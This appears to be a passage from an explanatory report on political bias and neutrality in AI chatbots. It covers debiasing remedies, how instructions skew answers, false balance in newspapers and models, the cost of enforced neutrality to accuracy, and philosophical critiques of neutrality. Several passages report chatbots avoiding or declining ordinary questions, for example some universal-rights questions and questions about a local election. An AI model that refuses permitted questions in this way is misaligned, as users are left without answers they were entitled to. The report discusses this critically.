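| Slanted request, no remedy | – | 1.72 |
| Slanted request, four-step prompt | – | 4.16 |
| Slanted request, DPO | – | 3.98 |
| Jailbreak, self-correction | 2.47 | 4.49 |
| Jailbreak, self-correction and four-step prompt | 3.47 | 4.56 |

The paper's text gives 2.14 as the average score without a remedy, but its scores for the individual models average 1.72. On either figure, the four-step prompt restored most of the lost neutrality and did slightly better than fine-tuning, without changing any weights. The prompt worked better for some models than for others. Ministral 3 14B scored 3.20 with it, compared with 3.85 on neutral requests. Self-correction worked for all five models but required generating text three times.

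No people rated the summaries, so it is unknown whether readers would rate them as neutral as Qwen did. Summarising is also easier than answering an open question about, for example, gun control, where the model has to choose which views to present instead of taking them from the speakers in a transcript. The remedies also override what the user asked for, which suits a parliamentary archive better than a chatbot that people use to draft speeches.

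### Instructions that remove balance by accident

Instructions that never mention politics can also make answers one-sided. The Washington Post's June 2026 test, reported by The Decoder, limited the models' answers to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, repeated the test while removing the restrictions in stages.

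| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-only answers | Claude Opus 4.8, left-only answers |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post's published result | 80% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt or fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

A model can hardly fit two sides of an argument into 30 words. The instruction "Do not give the essay a title" also seemed to matter, but the difference was within the margin of error. If the effect is real, it may be because the word "essay" suggests arguing a case.

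The post is one person's work and relies on language models as judges, with some checks by hand. It still shows that the 80% figure describes GPT-5.5 under unusual instructions. However, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers to the questions that remained in the last stage showed at least some preference for the left, compared with 29.5% of Claude's. Most of those GPT-5.5 answers presented both sides, so a developer who checks only that both sides appear would miss the preference.

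Deliberate political instructions have even larger effects. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026), the system prompt's framing explained between 88% and 96% of the variation in models' positions, depending on the political axis, while the choice of model explained less than 3%. The prompts' share is high partly because the researchers wrote them to span the political spectrum. Still, a company that builds a product on someone else's model can evidently replace a balanced default with a slanted one.

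### Balance in the wrong place

The best-documented cases of misplaced balance are old. In Fisher and colleagues' 2025 test, which included 48 questions about universal rights such as freedom from slavery and torture, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave many-sided answers to most of these questions and avoided another 16.7%. GPT-4o answered 64.6% of them directly. In February 2024, a user asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and it replied that this was for each person to decide. Hall reports that Google quickly fixed that answer.

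The LessWrong post offers some newer, indirect evidence. Its fringe questions include whether the United States should conquer territory for resources. The reported percentages are consistent with a full set of 150 answers per model, 55 of them to fringe questions. If so, GPT-5.5 gave only the left-leaning side in about 65% of those 55 answers, and Claude Opus 4.8 in about 25%. Claude may therefore still apply balance more widely than GPT-5.5. Whether that is a fault depends on the question, since a student may want to know how anyone could defend a war of conquest.

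Requiring balance can also lead to silence. The Fairness Doctrine, a US rule in force from 1949 until its repeal in 1987, required broadcasters to cover controversial political issues and present contrasting views. Hall notes that, according to critics, many broadcasters avoided such issues for fear of having to give airtime to everyone who wanted it. A language model can similarly avoid an issue by declining to answer.

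### The list of admissible views

The list of admissible views is the standard for judging a balanced answer, as the midpoint is elsewhere. The good answer about income tax presents two positions, 50% and 30%. If the list contains only those two, the answer's coverage is 100%. If the list also includes the third party's 10%, coverage drops to 2/3, or 67%. Validity is 100% either way. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* makes the general point that the target depends on who proposed the views, who judged them defensible and how the judges' disagreements were handled. It suggests that the list could vary with the group of people consulted, so an answer that covers every Swedish view might leave out several American ones.

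The LessWrong post offers an example of an explicit rule. It counted a question as a live debate only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. Anyone with a suitable poll can check whether a question meets this rule, which isn't possible with a standard like "reasonable". But the 30% threshold is arbitrary, and a view that belongs to neither party can't qualify. What counts as a live debate also changes as the parties' positions change. According to the post, Republicans have recently adopted positions that used to be far outside the American mainstream. Under its rule, a party can make a new position count as one side of a live debate by persuading 30% of its own supporters, even if everyone else still considers it extreme.

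## What enforced neutrality does to factual accuracy

A balanced answer can include a false view. A parent who asks whether vaccines cause autism needs to hear that they don't, and an even-handed survey of both positions would mislead the parent.

Enforcing neutrality can make a model less accurate in three ways. It may present settled questions as open, which is false balance. Training or steering the model against one side's text may make it less likely to state true claims that are popular with that side. The intervention may also damage the model's knowledge or reasoning on every subject, as careless fine-tuning did in the comparison of methods for reducing social bias.

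### The cost of giving both sides' claims the same probability

Suppose the left claims that crime rose last year and the right claims that it did not. Exactly one of the two claims is true. A neutrality rule requires the model to give both the same probability, p. The model's error is then 1 − p on the true claim and p on the false one, so its mean squared error is

E = ((1 − p)² + p²) / 2 = (p − 0.5)² + 0.25

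A square is never negative, so E is at least 0.25, and it equals 0.25 when p = 0.5. Without the rule, a perfectly informed model would give the true claim a probability of 1 and the false one a probability of 0, and its error would be 0. Better information does not help the constrained model, because the rule prevents it from using that information.

The calculation assumes that the dispute has a true answer and that the rule applies to the model's probabilities rather than to its tone or the length of its answers. The calculation does not apply to questions of value, such as whether equality matters more than liberty, because there is no agreed fact against which to measure the model's error.

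The rule must also apply to every pair of claims separately. A developer who only requires equal averages imposes a much smaller cost. Take 100 such pairs, with the left right about 60 and the right about 40. A perfectly informed model can meet the requirement by lowering its probability for the left's 60 true claims from 1 to 5/6 and raising its probability for the 60 opposing false claims from 0 to 1/6. Both sides' claims then average 0.5, and the mean squared error is

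0.6 × (1/6)² ≈ 0.017

If each side were right about 50 pairs, the cost would be zero.

Most tests developers use do not require equal probabilities. A model can apply the same standard of evidence to both claims about crime, find one true and the other false, and still satisfy neutrality of treatment. Accuracy can conflict with neutrality of effect, which means leaving the relative standing of opposing sides unchanged. A model that calls one side's claim false lowers that side's standing, even if it would have done the same to the other side.

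### False balance in newspapers and chatbots

Newspapers had this problem long before language models. Reporters traditionally give the legitimate spokespeople on each side of a dispute roughly equal attention. In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) measured how this convention affected coverage of global warming. They sampled 636 stories published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002 and compared them with the reports of the IPCC, the UN's climate panel.

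Of the 340 stories that dealt with the causes of warming, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to it and the view that natural fluctuations explain it entirely. Another 35% presented both views but emphasised the human contribution, the approach the Boykoffs considered closest to the science. About 6% emphasised doubts about the human contribution, and 6% mentioned only human causes.

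The timing suggests that politics, rather than a change in the evidence, produced the balance. In 1988 and 1989 most stories emphasised the human contribution. Balanced stories became the most common kind from 1990, as the issue grew more partisan and a small group of sceptics became regular sources for reporters. The Boykoffs quote earlier researchers who called balance a "surrogate for validity checks", because a reporter without the time or expertise to judge a claim can quote an opponent instead. A grader that scores answers for balance without checking facts has the same weakness.

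The 2004 figures no longer describe the press. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) coded 4,856 articles published between 2005 and 2019 in 17 newspapers from five English-speaking countries. Of the 2,662 that addressed the causes of climate change, 90% represented the science accurately. Only 150, or about 6%, gave false balance, and 113 denied or played down the human role. The two studies are not strictly comparable, since the later one included letters and editorials. Still, it seems that a profession can largely give up the habit of false balance.

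Chatbots may not have the habit to the same degree. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested whether three open models would soften their answers on climate change, vaccines and evolution when a user sounded sceptical, and found that they did not retreat towards false balance. However, the study tested pressure from users, which differs from a developer's instruction to present several sides. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's many-sided answers about universal rights show that a model can apply balance too widely.

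### Truthfulness training that moved models left

Training a model against one side's text would be especially risky if the model already associated that side with the truth. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, found such an association in reward models, the models that score answers during RLHF. Instead of using raters' choices, Fulay and colleagues trained reward models on pairs in which one answer was true and the other false, from four sources:

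- TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions
- FEVER, which contains claims based on Wikipedia
- SciQ, a set of science questions
- about 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods that GPT-4 and Gemini wrote for the experiment

The team trained reward models on each source, using three sizes of Pythia, an open family of base models, with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion weights. These reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, similar in style and length. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and source, and the gap usually grew with model size.

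The lean varied by topic. Each figure below combines two coefficients from the team's regression, the baseline lean and the adjustment for that topic. A negative number means the reward models preferred the left-leaning statements.

| Topic | Right-leaning score minus left-leaning score |
|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.232 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.124 |
| Renewable energy | −0.111 |
| Immigration | −0.101 |
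| Climate change | −0.066 |
| Healthcare | +0.017 |
| Taxation | +0.031 |
| Death penalty | +0.151 |

The results by topic do not fit well with the idea that the left is right more often. Climate change has the clearest scientific consensus of the topics on the list, yet its lean did not differ significantly from the baseline. Labour unions, where much of the dispute is about values and interests, had the largest lean to the left. Many of the political statements, such as the statement that abortion should be illegal, cannot be true or false in the way a science answer can. The reward models must therefore have learned something other than factual correctness.

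Fulay and colleagues tested two other explanations for the lean. One was that the truthfulness data contained political content. They searched for keywords, checked the results manually, and found such content in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other sources, including a SciQ question whose correct answer is that human actions caused recent warming. They removed this material before training, and the lean still appeared.

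The other possible explanation was style, since a reward model could confuse false statements with right-leaning ones if both contained more words such as "not". To test this, the team trained a much simpler model on the same data, which considers only sequences of up to three words. It showed a similar lean when trained on the facts and falsehoods written by GPT-4 and Gemini, so style may explain the lean there. It did not follow the same pattern on the other three sources.

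GPT-3.5 may also have written less typical political statements for the right than for the left. When the team had a small Google model classify the statements, it gave the left-leaning ones an average probability of 81% of being liberal and the right-leaning ones an average probability of 65% of being conservative. The team acknowledges that it cannot rule out a systematic difference in style, and it leaves the source of the lean open.

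This result is now old and comes from small models that score text, so it does not show that a current chatbot would move left if its developer trained it to be truthful. The team also did not test whether training a model to be politically balanced made it less truthful. That reverse effect is plausible if the association exists, but the experiment supports it only indirectly. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* draws a different lesson from the same finding, which is that developers need a separate step to correct a lean if truthfulness training itself creates one.

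### Unequal quality of political news

A developer who balances a model's sources by party may have to accept less accurate ones. Fisher and colleagues give this as a reason neutrality may be undesirable, citing research on the news people share.

The best-known study in that research, by Mohsen Mosleh, David Rand and colleagues, appeared in Nature in October 2024. MIT Sloan's *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024) describes how the team sampled 9,000 politically active Twitter users before the 2020 US election, half of whom had shared a pro-Trump hashtag and half a pro-Biden one. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group. The Trump group had also shared four times more links to low-quality news sites, which could explain the difference. Reason reports that JD Vance had instead attributed disparities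 of this kind to political bias.

That comparison depends on who decides which sites are low-quality, and fact-checkers may lean left. The team therefore collected two sets of ratings for 60 news sites, one from eight professional fact-checkers and one from a politically balanced group of ordinary people. *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter*, an earlier paper by Mosleh and Rand, shows how such balancing works. They surveyed 970 Americans and calculated

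trust = (average rating by Democrats + average rating by Republicans) / 2

so neither party's supporters could outvote the other's. According to a Bloomberg Opinion column by Flam, the Nature study also used a group made up only of Republicans. The fact-checkers' ratings and the balanced ratings both produced the fourfold difference. The team found similar patterns in seven other data sets, which together covered 16 countries.

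Rating whole websites is still crude, because a true story on a poor site counts as low-quality and people may distrust a site they have never heard of. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) avoids both problems by examining individual posts on X. Under X's Community Notes system, users propose corrections to misleading posts, and X publishes a correction only if users who normally disagree rate it helpful.

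Between January 2023 and June 2024, about 60% of the proposed notes in the data set concerned posts by Republicans. The share was 70% among the 19,569 notes that passed the test of cross-party agreement, 2.3 times the share for Democrats. The gap was widest on health, where Republicans had written 82% of the flagged posts, and narrowest on the economy, at 64%. A random sample of posts contained more by Democrats, so the gap does not come from Republicans posting more. Two other methods of inferring a user's party gave ratios of 1.7 and 2.1. Users choose which posts to write notes about, so the figures do not show what share of each party's posts are false.

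Rand cautions that the Twitter users in the Nature study do not represent Americans in general. They are even less representative of conservative writing. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* found that conservative users shared lower-quality news on each of seven platforms, but also that users of right-leaning platforms shared more high-quality right-leaning sources than users elsewhere did. A developer can therefore set a standard of quality first, then look for political balance among the sources that meet it. The PoliTune training pair put political slant before quality by rating reliance on Breitbart and Fox News above cross-checking several outlets.

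The two studies are more directly relevant to how a chatbot corrects its users. If one side's supporters repeat false claims more often, a chatbot that corrects every false claim will correct that side more often. A tester who counts corrections by party would then record a bias even though the chatbot applied the same rule to everyone. As Mosleh and colleagues point out about suspensions, unequal results prove neither that the rule is biased nor that it is fair. The tester has to check whether the chatbot corrects equally false claims from both sides equally often.

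### Measurements of accuracy after debiasing

Experiments on political debiasing usually check that a model still writes well, which is easier than checking that what it writes is true. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) tested models on summarising sets of news articles, with and without several debiasing prompts. Most of the prompts barely changed performance, but the one that made the summaries most neutral lowered it. Performance at summarising does not show whether the summaries are true, because a good summary can repeat errors in the articles.

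Other studies leave a similar gap:

| Intervention | What the study checked besides bias | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with political neurons frozen (Zhang and colleagues) | Grammar and relevance | Not measured |
| Reinforcement learning for equal treatment (*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*) | Helpfulness | Not in the main results |
| Steering towards neutrality (Nadeem and colleagues) | Length, repetition and grammar | Not measured |
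| Neutrality prompt (Westwood, Grimmer and Hall) | Readers' ratings of quality and trust | Not measured |
| Steering against social bias (Siddique and colleagues) | General knowledge | Fell by 3.9 points |
| Reinforcement learning against social bias (Reddy and colleagues) | Answers to questions about misconceptions | Rose |

The two experiments that measured factual knowledge concern stereotypes about groups of people, and they produced opposite results. They show that general damage to factual knowledge is avoidable, but provide little evidence about political claims. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* states that its method changes only positions disputed between left and right and leaves consensus positions in place, but its main results do not test this claim. Tam's steering experiment provides some evidence of harm, since even weak steering made the model attribute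 invented quotations to real politicians. But Tam steered the model to one side, and the example does not show how often steering towards the centre would cause such errors.

To test whether debiasing affects a model's factual accuracy, a tester could use questions with known answers, half with answers that the left likes to cite and half with answers that the right likes to cite. The tester would score the halves separately, because an overall score can hide a change. Suppose a model answers 90% of the first half correctly and 70% of the second. If debiasing brings both to 80%, overall accuracy stays at 80%, even though the model has become worse at stating facts that favour the left. A developer should want the lower score to rise without the higher one falling. The tester could also add questions with no political content to check whether debiasing had reduced accuracy on other subjects.

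### Errors that debiasing can correct

Reducing a model's political bias can also remove factual errors. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* cites a study by Huff and Lucas, who found that language models more readily classified hypothetical incidents as terrorism when the perpetrator was Muslim or right-wing than when the perpetrator was Christian or left-wing. If two incidents differ only in the perpetrator's religion or politics, and the definition of terrorism doesn't depend on which religion or politics is involved, a model that classifies them differently is wrong about at least one. Accuracy therefore requires equal treatment in such cases, though equal treatment isn't sufficient, because a model could misclassify both incidents.

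Omissions also mislead. Besides one-sided citation, the paper's list of manipulation techniques includes leaving out the background needed to understand an event and presenting an opponent's most extreme supporters as typical. An answer can use all of these techniques without stating anything false. A user who reads about a policy's drawbacks but not its benefits will probably misjudge its effects, so adding the missing evidence makes the answer both less biased and more informative. *Polistemics* found that models also made a plainer kind of error, handling information about some German parties less accurately than information about others.

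The calculation about mirrored claims can show when even crude neutrality is an improvement. Suppose a partisan model always gives a probability of 0.9 to its own side's claim and 0.1 to the opposing one. Its squared error is 0.01 when its side is right and 0.81 when its side is wrong. If its side is right in a fraction f of disputes, the average error is

E = 0.01f + 0.81(1 − f) = 0.81 − 0.8f

Suppose a partisan model gives each of its side's claims a probability of 0.9. Its mean squared error is below 0.25, the error from giving every claim a probability of 0.5, only if more than 70% of those claims are true. If 60% are true, its error is 0.33, so giving every claim a probability of 0.5 would make it more accurate. A model that weighed the evidence for each claim could do better than either. Whether neutrality reduces accuracy therefore depends partly on how good the model's judgement was.

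### Neutral on values, accurate on facts

The usual way to resolve the conflict between neutrality and accuracy is to be neutral about values and accurate about facts. President Trump's order on federal AI purchases similarly requires both truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. This approach works well for questions that are only about values or only about facts, but political questions often involve both.

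The history of *Balance as bias* shows how easily even careful researchers mix scientific findings with policy recommendations. Boykoff and Boykoff also measured coverage of what governments should do about warming. They found that 78% of the relevant stories gave roughly equal attention to responses ranging from cautious to urgent and from voluntary to mandatory. They counted this as bias too, because scientists had called for immediate and mandatory action. Inkstain's blog post *boykoff revisited* (2008) objects that the paper treated a policy recommendation as a scientific finding.

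The post points out that Maxwell Boykoff later drew the distinction himself. In a 2007 debate, a moderator asked the Republican presidential candidates whether they believed climate change was "a serious threat and caused by human activity". Boykoff criticised her for combining two questions. He wrote in 2008 that scientists agree that humans contribute to climate change, but that whether it is a serious threat is a judgement open to legitimate debate. On that view, 53% of stories still gave false balance on causes, but the 78% figure mostly describes ordinary coverage of a political dispute.

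A chatbot can separate a mixed question in the same way. Suppose a user asks whether their country should close its coal power stations by 2035:

| Part of the question | Kind | What the answer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Does burning coal warm the climate? | Settled fact | Say that it does |
| How much would closing the stations raise electricity prices? | Open factual question | Give the range of estimates and explain why they differ |
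| How many of the workers would find similar jobs? | Open factual question | Describe the evidence and how uncertain it is |
| How much should future damage count against present costs? | Value | Set out the main views |
| Who should pay for the change? | Value | Set out the main views |

This removes most of the conflict with accuracy. Equal probabilities are a serious error only in the first row, because the best answer to the open factual questions is uncertain and the questions of value have no factually correct answer.

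Some factual claims still contain hidden value judgments. To compare the cost of closing a power station now with damage from warming later, economists reduce future amounts by a fixed percentage for each year. At 1% a year, damage of $100 in 50 years counts as about $61 today. At 5%, it counts as about $9. The percentage depends partly on forecasts of economic growth and partly on a judgment about how much the interests of future people should matter. So a chatbot that gives a single figure for the cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide takes a position on the fourth row of the table, even though the figure looks purely factual.

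Separating the parts also doesn't determine which facts to mention first or how much space to give each. An answer that opens with flooded cities and one that opens with unemployed miners can contain the same true statements. The developer still needs paired prompts, or readers from both sides, to detect slant in order and emphasis.

### Who decides what is settled

Someone has to decide which questions have settled answers and so belong in the first row of the table. For climate change, McAllister and colleagues relied on scientific assessments and on surveys of the research, which found that 97% of relevant experts agree that humans contribute to it. Few political disputes have a body like the IPCC or a comparable measure of expert agreement. Fulay and colleagues add that any factual issue can become political and that what counts as political varies between cultures, so a list of settled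 facts made in one country may not suit another.

Experts can also be wrong. Most geologists rejected continental drift for decades after Alfred Wegener proposed it in 1912, and accepted it only in the 1960s, when evidence from the ocean floor supported it. But the possibility of error is a reason for a model to be less certain, and it does not justify treating both sides as equally likely to be right. If experts are right about a kind of question with probability c, and the model gives their claim that probability and the opposing claim 1 − c, its expected squared error is

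E = c(1 − c)² + (1 − c)c² = c(1 − c)

For c = 0.9, that is 0.09, well below the 0.25 a model gets by giving both claims equal probability. The advantage disappears only when experts do no better than chance.

Estimating c is harder, particularly if the experts in a field mostly share one side's politics. Their errors may then favour that side, and a model that follows them will have the same slant. The developer could ask a politically balanced panel instead, as Mosleh and colleagues did for news sites, or require agreement between people who usually disagree, as Community Notes does. Either approach makes it harder to dismiss the result as one side's opinion.

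Requiring agreement has its own drawbacks. Only about 9% of the notes that users proposed in Renault and colleagues' data passed the test, and for posts by Joe Biden only 13 of 1,011 did. Many of the rejected notes were probably wrong or trivial, but some accurate ones may have failed because the subject was too divisive. A chatbot that treated a fact as settled only if both parties' supporters accepted it would also share the weakness of the LessWrong post's 30% rule, since a party could make the fact count as unsettled by persuading its own supporters to deny it. Something like this happened to newspaper coverage of climate change in 1990.

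A developer can at least let others challenge the decision by publishing the questions it treats as settled, the evidence for each, and the date of the last review. The date matters because a model trained to state a consensus will keep stating it after the evidence changes, until the developer retrains it or gives it newer sources.

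## Whether any political centre is itself a position

A developer who has listed the settled facts still has to decide how the model should handle questions of value. Fisher and colleagues argue that the usual answer, neutrality, is impossible for any model. They draw on a long dispute among political philosophers about whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life, and hold that the same principles apply to private actors such as AI developers.

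Critics of neutrality combine three charges that have different implications for developers: that it is contradictory, that it is unattainable, and that it rests on values. A developer cannot get closer to a contradictory goal, but an unattainable one can still be worth approaching. A goal that rests on values may be a good one if the developer is willing to defend those values.

### Moderate views are views

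One argument concerns the middle of the political spectrum:

1. A neutral model takes no political position.
2. Every point between left and right is a political position, including the midpoint.
3. Therefore, a model at the midpoint is not neutral.

The claim that a political centre is itself a position is hard to fault. In the invented country with the disputed top tax rate, someone who wants a rate of 40% disagrees with both main parties and could run for office on that platform. *Pretending To Be Wise*, an essay on reasoning, makes a similar point about people who present themselves as above disputes such as the one over abortion. It calls their stance a definite judgment, "every bit as particular as" a slogan for either side.

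People may also treat neutrality as a stance. The Rotman School of Management reports research in which participants found people who stayed neutral on controversial issues at least as morally suspect as people who opposed the participants' view. But the participants were judging politicians, colleagues and relatives, and they may not expect a chatbot to take a stand. Americans who rated chatbots' answers gave the unslanted ones the highest marks for quality.

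Iwasa (2010) gives the argument a mathematical form in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*. Suppose a neutral state must supply an amount of some good that is equally far from what each citizen wants. If one citizen wants −4 and another wants 6, the state can supply 1, which is 5 away from both. If a third citizen wants 1, the distances become 5, 5 and 0, so the state favours the third citizen. No other amount is equally far from all three. With millions of citizens, an equidistant amount almost certainly doesn't exist.

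Iwasa adds that the state could come close to neutrality by supplying an amount that nobody wants. At 1,000, the distances are 1,004, 994 and 999, which are nearly equal in proportion. But the gap between the smallest and largest distances has grown from 5 to 10, so 1,000 is more neutral only if neutrality is measured by ratios rather than differences. A chatbot does something similar when it answers a question about tax rates with a remark about the history of coins, which is about equally unhelpful to everyone.

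The centre also varies between countries and over time. Swedish politics is probably further left than American politics on tax and welfare, so a model centred for Sweden would lean left in the United States. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to women over 30 who met a property qualification, while most men could vote at 21. This was a compromise between people who wanted equal voting rights and people who wanted none for women, and few would now call it neutral. Even within one country and one year, the centre depends on the reference population, as in the tax example, where the median voter wanted 44%.

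These points show that the midpoint isn't neutral, but they don't undermine the rule of treating swapped requests alike, because that rule doesn't place the model anywhere on the spectrum. For example, a model can write equally good cases for 50% and for 30% without recommending 40%.

### Aim, justification, treatment and effect

Philosophers who defend neutrality disagree about what a neutral state has to keep equal. In *Liberal Neutrality*, the political theorist Alan Patten starts from the idea that a state adopts a policy with certain intentions, and the policy has effects. Someone checking for neutrality can look at the intentions, the policy or the effects, and "intentions" can mean either the policy's aim or the reasons behind it. The middle column of the table summarises Patten's definitions, and the right-hand column adapts them to chatbots.

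| Kind of neutrality | What a neutral state does | What a neutral developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Adopts no policy in order to make one way of life more or less successful | Does not train the model in order to help or harm one side |
| Justification | Does not base its policies on a judgment about the value of a way of life | Does not base its rules on a judgment that one side is right |
| Treatment | Accommodates rival ways of life equally in its policies | Has the model handle opposing sides by the same rules |
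| Effect | Makes no way of life more or less successful than its rivals, relative to a baseline, without offsetting the difference | Has the model leave the relative standing of opposing sides unchanged |

John Rawls described neutrality of aim in *Political Liberalism* (1993). According to Fisher and colleagues, he wrote that neutrality may mean that the state does nothing intended to favour one comprehensive doctrine (a person's overall view of right, wrong and the good life) over another. President Trump's order on federal AI purchases partly takes this approach, since it prohibits developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgments.

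Patten objects that neutral intentions are too easy a standard to meet. Suppose a government gives the majority religion official status because it expects citizens to obey a state associated with their church, and takes no view on whether that religion is true. Its aim and reasons are neutral between religions, yet it openly favours one. By the same standard, a developer that trained its chatbot to praise the governing party just to win contracts would count as neutral.

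Neutrality of effect has the opposite fault, because almost nothing satisfies it. Patten points out that even basic freedoms have unequal effects, since dull and unpopular ways of life lose followers when people are free to leave them. Rawls concluded that the state must give up on neutrality of effect. Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, summarise his reason, which is that educational institutions inevitably change the social climate in which people form their views, and trying to counteract this is futile. The same is true of a chatbot that millions of people use to learn about politics. If it informs them at all, some will change their minds, probably not in equal numbers in each direction.

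Unlike Rawls, Clarke (2014), in *Consequential Neutrality Revivified*, defends a version of consequential neutrality based on people's opportunities to pursue their way of life rather than how well they succeed. For a chatbot, this would mean giving both sides an equal chance to be heard and accepting whatever readers then decide, which is close to neutrality of treatment.

Patten proposes neutrality of treatment, and he gives two examples to show how it differs from the others. In the first, a state taxes the goods used in one way of life at 15% and those used in a rival way of life at 25%. This is unequal treatment even if the tax changes nobody's behaviour and the state has no opinion on either way of life. In the second, a local authority opens a field to any team sport. Many residents play softball there, but too few want to play cricket to form two teams. The authority has treated both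 groups equally, even though the results are very unequal.

DeVries (2020) is less optimistic about states, arguing that they cannot simply avoid giving unequal advantages to different ideas of the good life, and that "hands-on neutrality" fails to respect citizens as moral equals, whether it concerns resources or welfare. DeVries does see a role for neutrality based on lotteries, under more limited conditions. Randomly choosing which side to present first in a language model's answer is a simple lottery.

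### When equal treatment changes the balance

Suppose that 100 people use a chatbot to read about a plan to ban cars from their city centre. Sixty support the ban and 40 oppose it. They all get the same balanced answer, and it persuades 20% of each camp to switch. Twelve supporters become opponents and eight opponents become supporters:

support = 60 − 12 + 8 = 56

opposition = 40 − 8 + 12 = 44

Equal treatment has helped the minority view by four percentage points. The answer didn't have to contain any slant to do this, because the larger camp simply had more people to lose. If m is the majority's share and s is the fraction of each camp that switches, then

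m′ − 0.5 = (1 − 2s) × (m − 0.5)

With s = 0.2, each such answer shrinks the gap between the camps by 40%, from 20 points to 12 and then to 7.2.

To keep the split at 60 to 40, equal numbers of people would have to switch in each direction. If 12 of the 60 supporters change their minds, so must 12 of the 40 opponents, which is 20% of supporters but 30% of opponents. The model would have to argue more persuasively for the ban than against it just because the ban was already more popular, and do the opposite if opinion reversed. A paired-prompt test would rightly record this as bias. In this example, a developer can have both neutrality of treatment and neutrality of effect only if the camps are the same size or nobody changes their mind.

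The example also shows that "equal effect" is ambiguous. Each camp lost the same proportion of its original members, so by that measure the answer affected them equally. The effect was unequal only when measured by their shares of the total. Someone has to choose a measure before judging whether the effect was neutral.

Joseph Raz, whose *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) is the best-known attack on the neutral state, distinguished two goals such a state could have. The narrower goal is neutrality about people's chances of living by the ideals they already have. The wider goal adds neutrality about which ideals they will adopt. Iwasa reports that another philosopher, Wojciech Sadurski, considers the narrower goal realistic but the wider one impossible and unnecessary. For a chatbot, the narrower goal covers tasks such as drafting a speech for someone who already opposes the car ban. The wider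 goal also covers how answers affect readers' opinions, including the change in the 60–40 split.

### Staying silent can favour the stronger side

A developer might hope to avoid all this by having the model say nothing, but there is an argument against that as well:

1. If an outsider stays out of a dispute, the stronger side keeps its advantage.
2. Letting a side keep its advantage favours that side.
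3. Therefore, staying out of a dispute is not neutral.

Iwasa illustrates the problem with a case from the philosopher Alan Montefiore. Two children each ask their father to support them in a quarrel. The older and stronger child will win whether he refuses to intervene or helps both equally, so the weaker child may well think this an odd kind of neutrality. Fisher and colleagues mention similar arguments about racism in the United States and about wars in which neutral countries' inaction helps the stronger nation.

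The second premise is the weak one. Staying out favours the stronger child only when compared with a quarrel between equals, since the outcome is the same as if the father had not been there. Raz himself concludes from the case that neutrality and fairness are different, and that acting neutrally can be unfair. The father may be right to help the weaker child, but he would be acting out of fairness rather than neutrality.

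The same distinction applies to a chatbot that refuses all questions about a race for county judge. It treats the candidates equally, but its refusals help the one whose name voters already recognise. That effect is a good reason for the developer to let the model answer, but it doesn't show that the refusals were biased.

A harder case from Raz comes closer to showing that neutrality is contradictory. Uruguay had no commercial or other ties with either side in a war between Somalia and Ethiopia. Suppose it could have sold them a commodity that both could use but only one was short of. Most people would say Uruguay broke its neutrality if it began supplying one side with militarily useful goods after the fighting started. But if withholding help counts as hindering, Uruguay also broke its neutrality by not supplying them, which would ordinarily count as staying neutral.

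Sadurski replied that each side goes to war with reasonable expectations about who will supply it, so Uruguay hinders nobody by withholding goods that nobody expected. Iwasa answered that reasonable people can form different expectations from the same circumstances. A chatbot can face the same problem if it has written campaign leaflets for years and then stops for both parties a month before an election. The party that had relied on it more would see this as a hindrance, and the other as a rule that applied to everyone.

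A decision can be neutral compared with doing nothing but not compared with existing expectations, or the reverse. These are two different standards, each of them clear, so Raz's case does not prove that neutrality contradicts itself. But the word "neutral" doesn't indicate which standard to use. Raz thought there were always several baselines that led to conflicting verdicts, with no rational grounds for preferring one. If he was right, choosing a baseline requires a judgment that cannot be derived from neutrality, which is a version of the charge that neutrality rests on values.

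Fisher and colleagues also argue that neutrality is often impossible to verify. Drawing on *Political Neutrality* (2014), a collection of essays edited by Roberto Merrill and Daniel Weinstock, they say that nobody can be certain of an action's consequences or fully know a decision-maker's intentions. This makes neutrality of effect and neutrality of aim very hard to verify. An official enforcing President Trump's order would struggle to prove that a developer had deliberately encoded a political lean in a model. Neutrality of treatment is easier to check because a tester can compare two answers.

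### The values behind neutrality

The remaining argument is about the reasons for wanting neutrality at all:

1. Anyone who chooses neutrality needs a reason, such as tolerance or respect for people's right to make up their own minds.
2. Some political outlooks reject that reason.
3. Therefore, choosing neutrality means siding against those outlooks.

Fisher and colleagues make this point about tolerance and civility, which Rawls linked to neutrality. Iwasa quotes the legal scholar Michael Perry, who wrote more bluntly that there is "no neutral justification for neutral political justification". A theocrat who believes the state should lead people to the true religion does not see a state that stays out of religion as impartial. Iwasa adds that a minimal state is not neutral either, since it favours libertarians. Likewise, a chatbot that withholds its opinions suits users who think politics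 is a matter for individual judgment, but not those who think failing to condemn evil is itself wrong.

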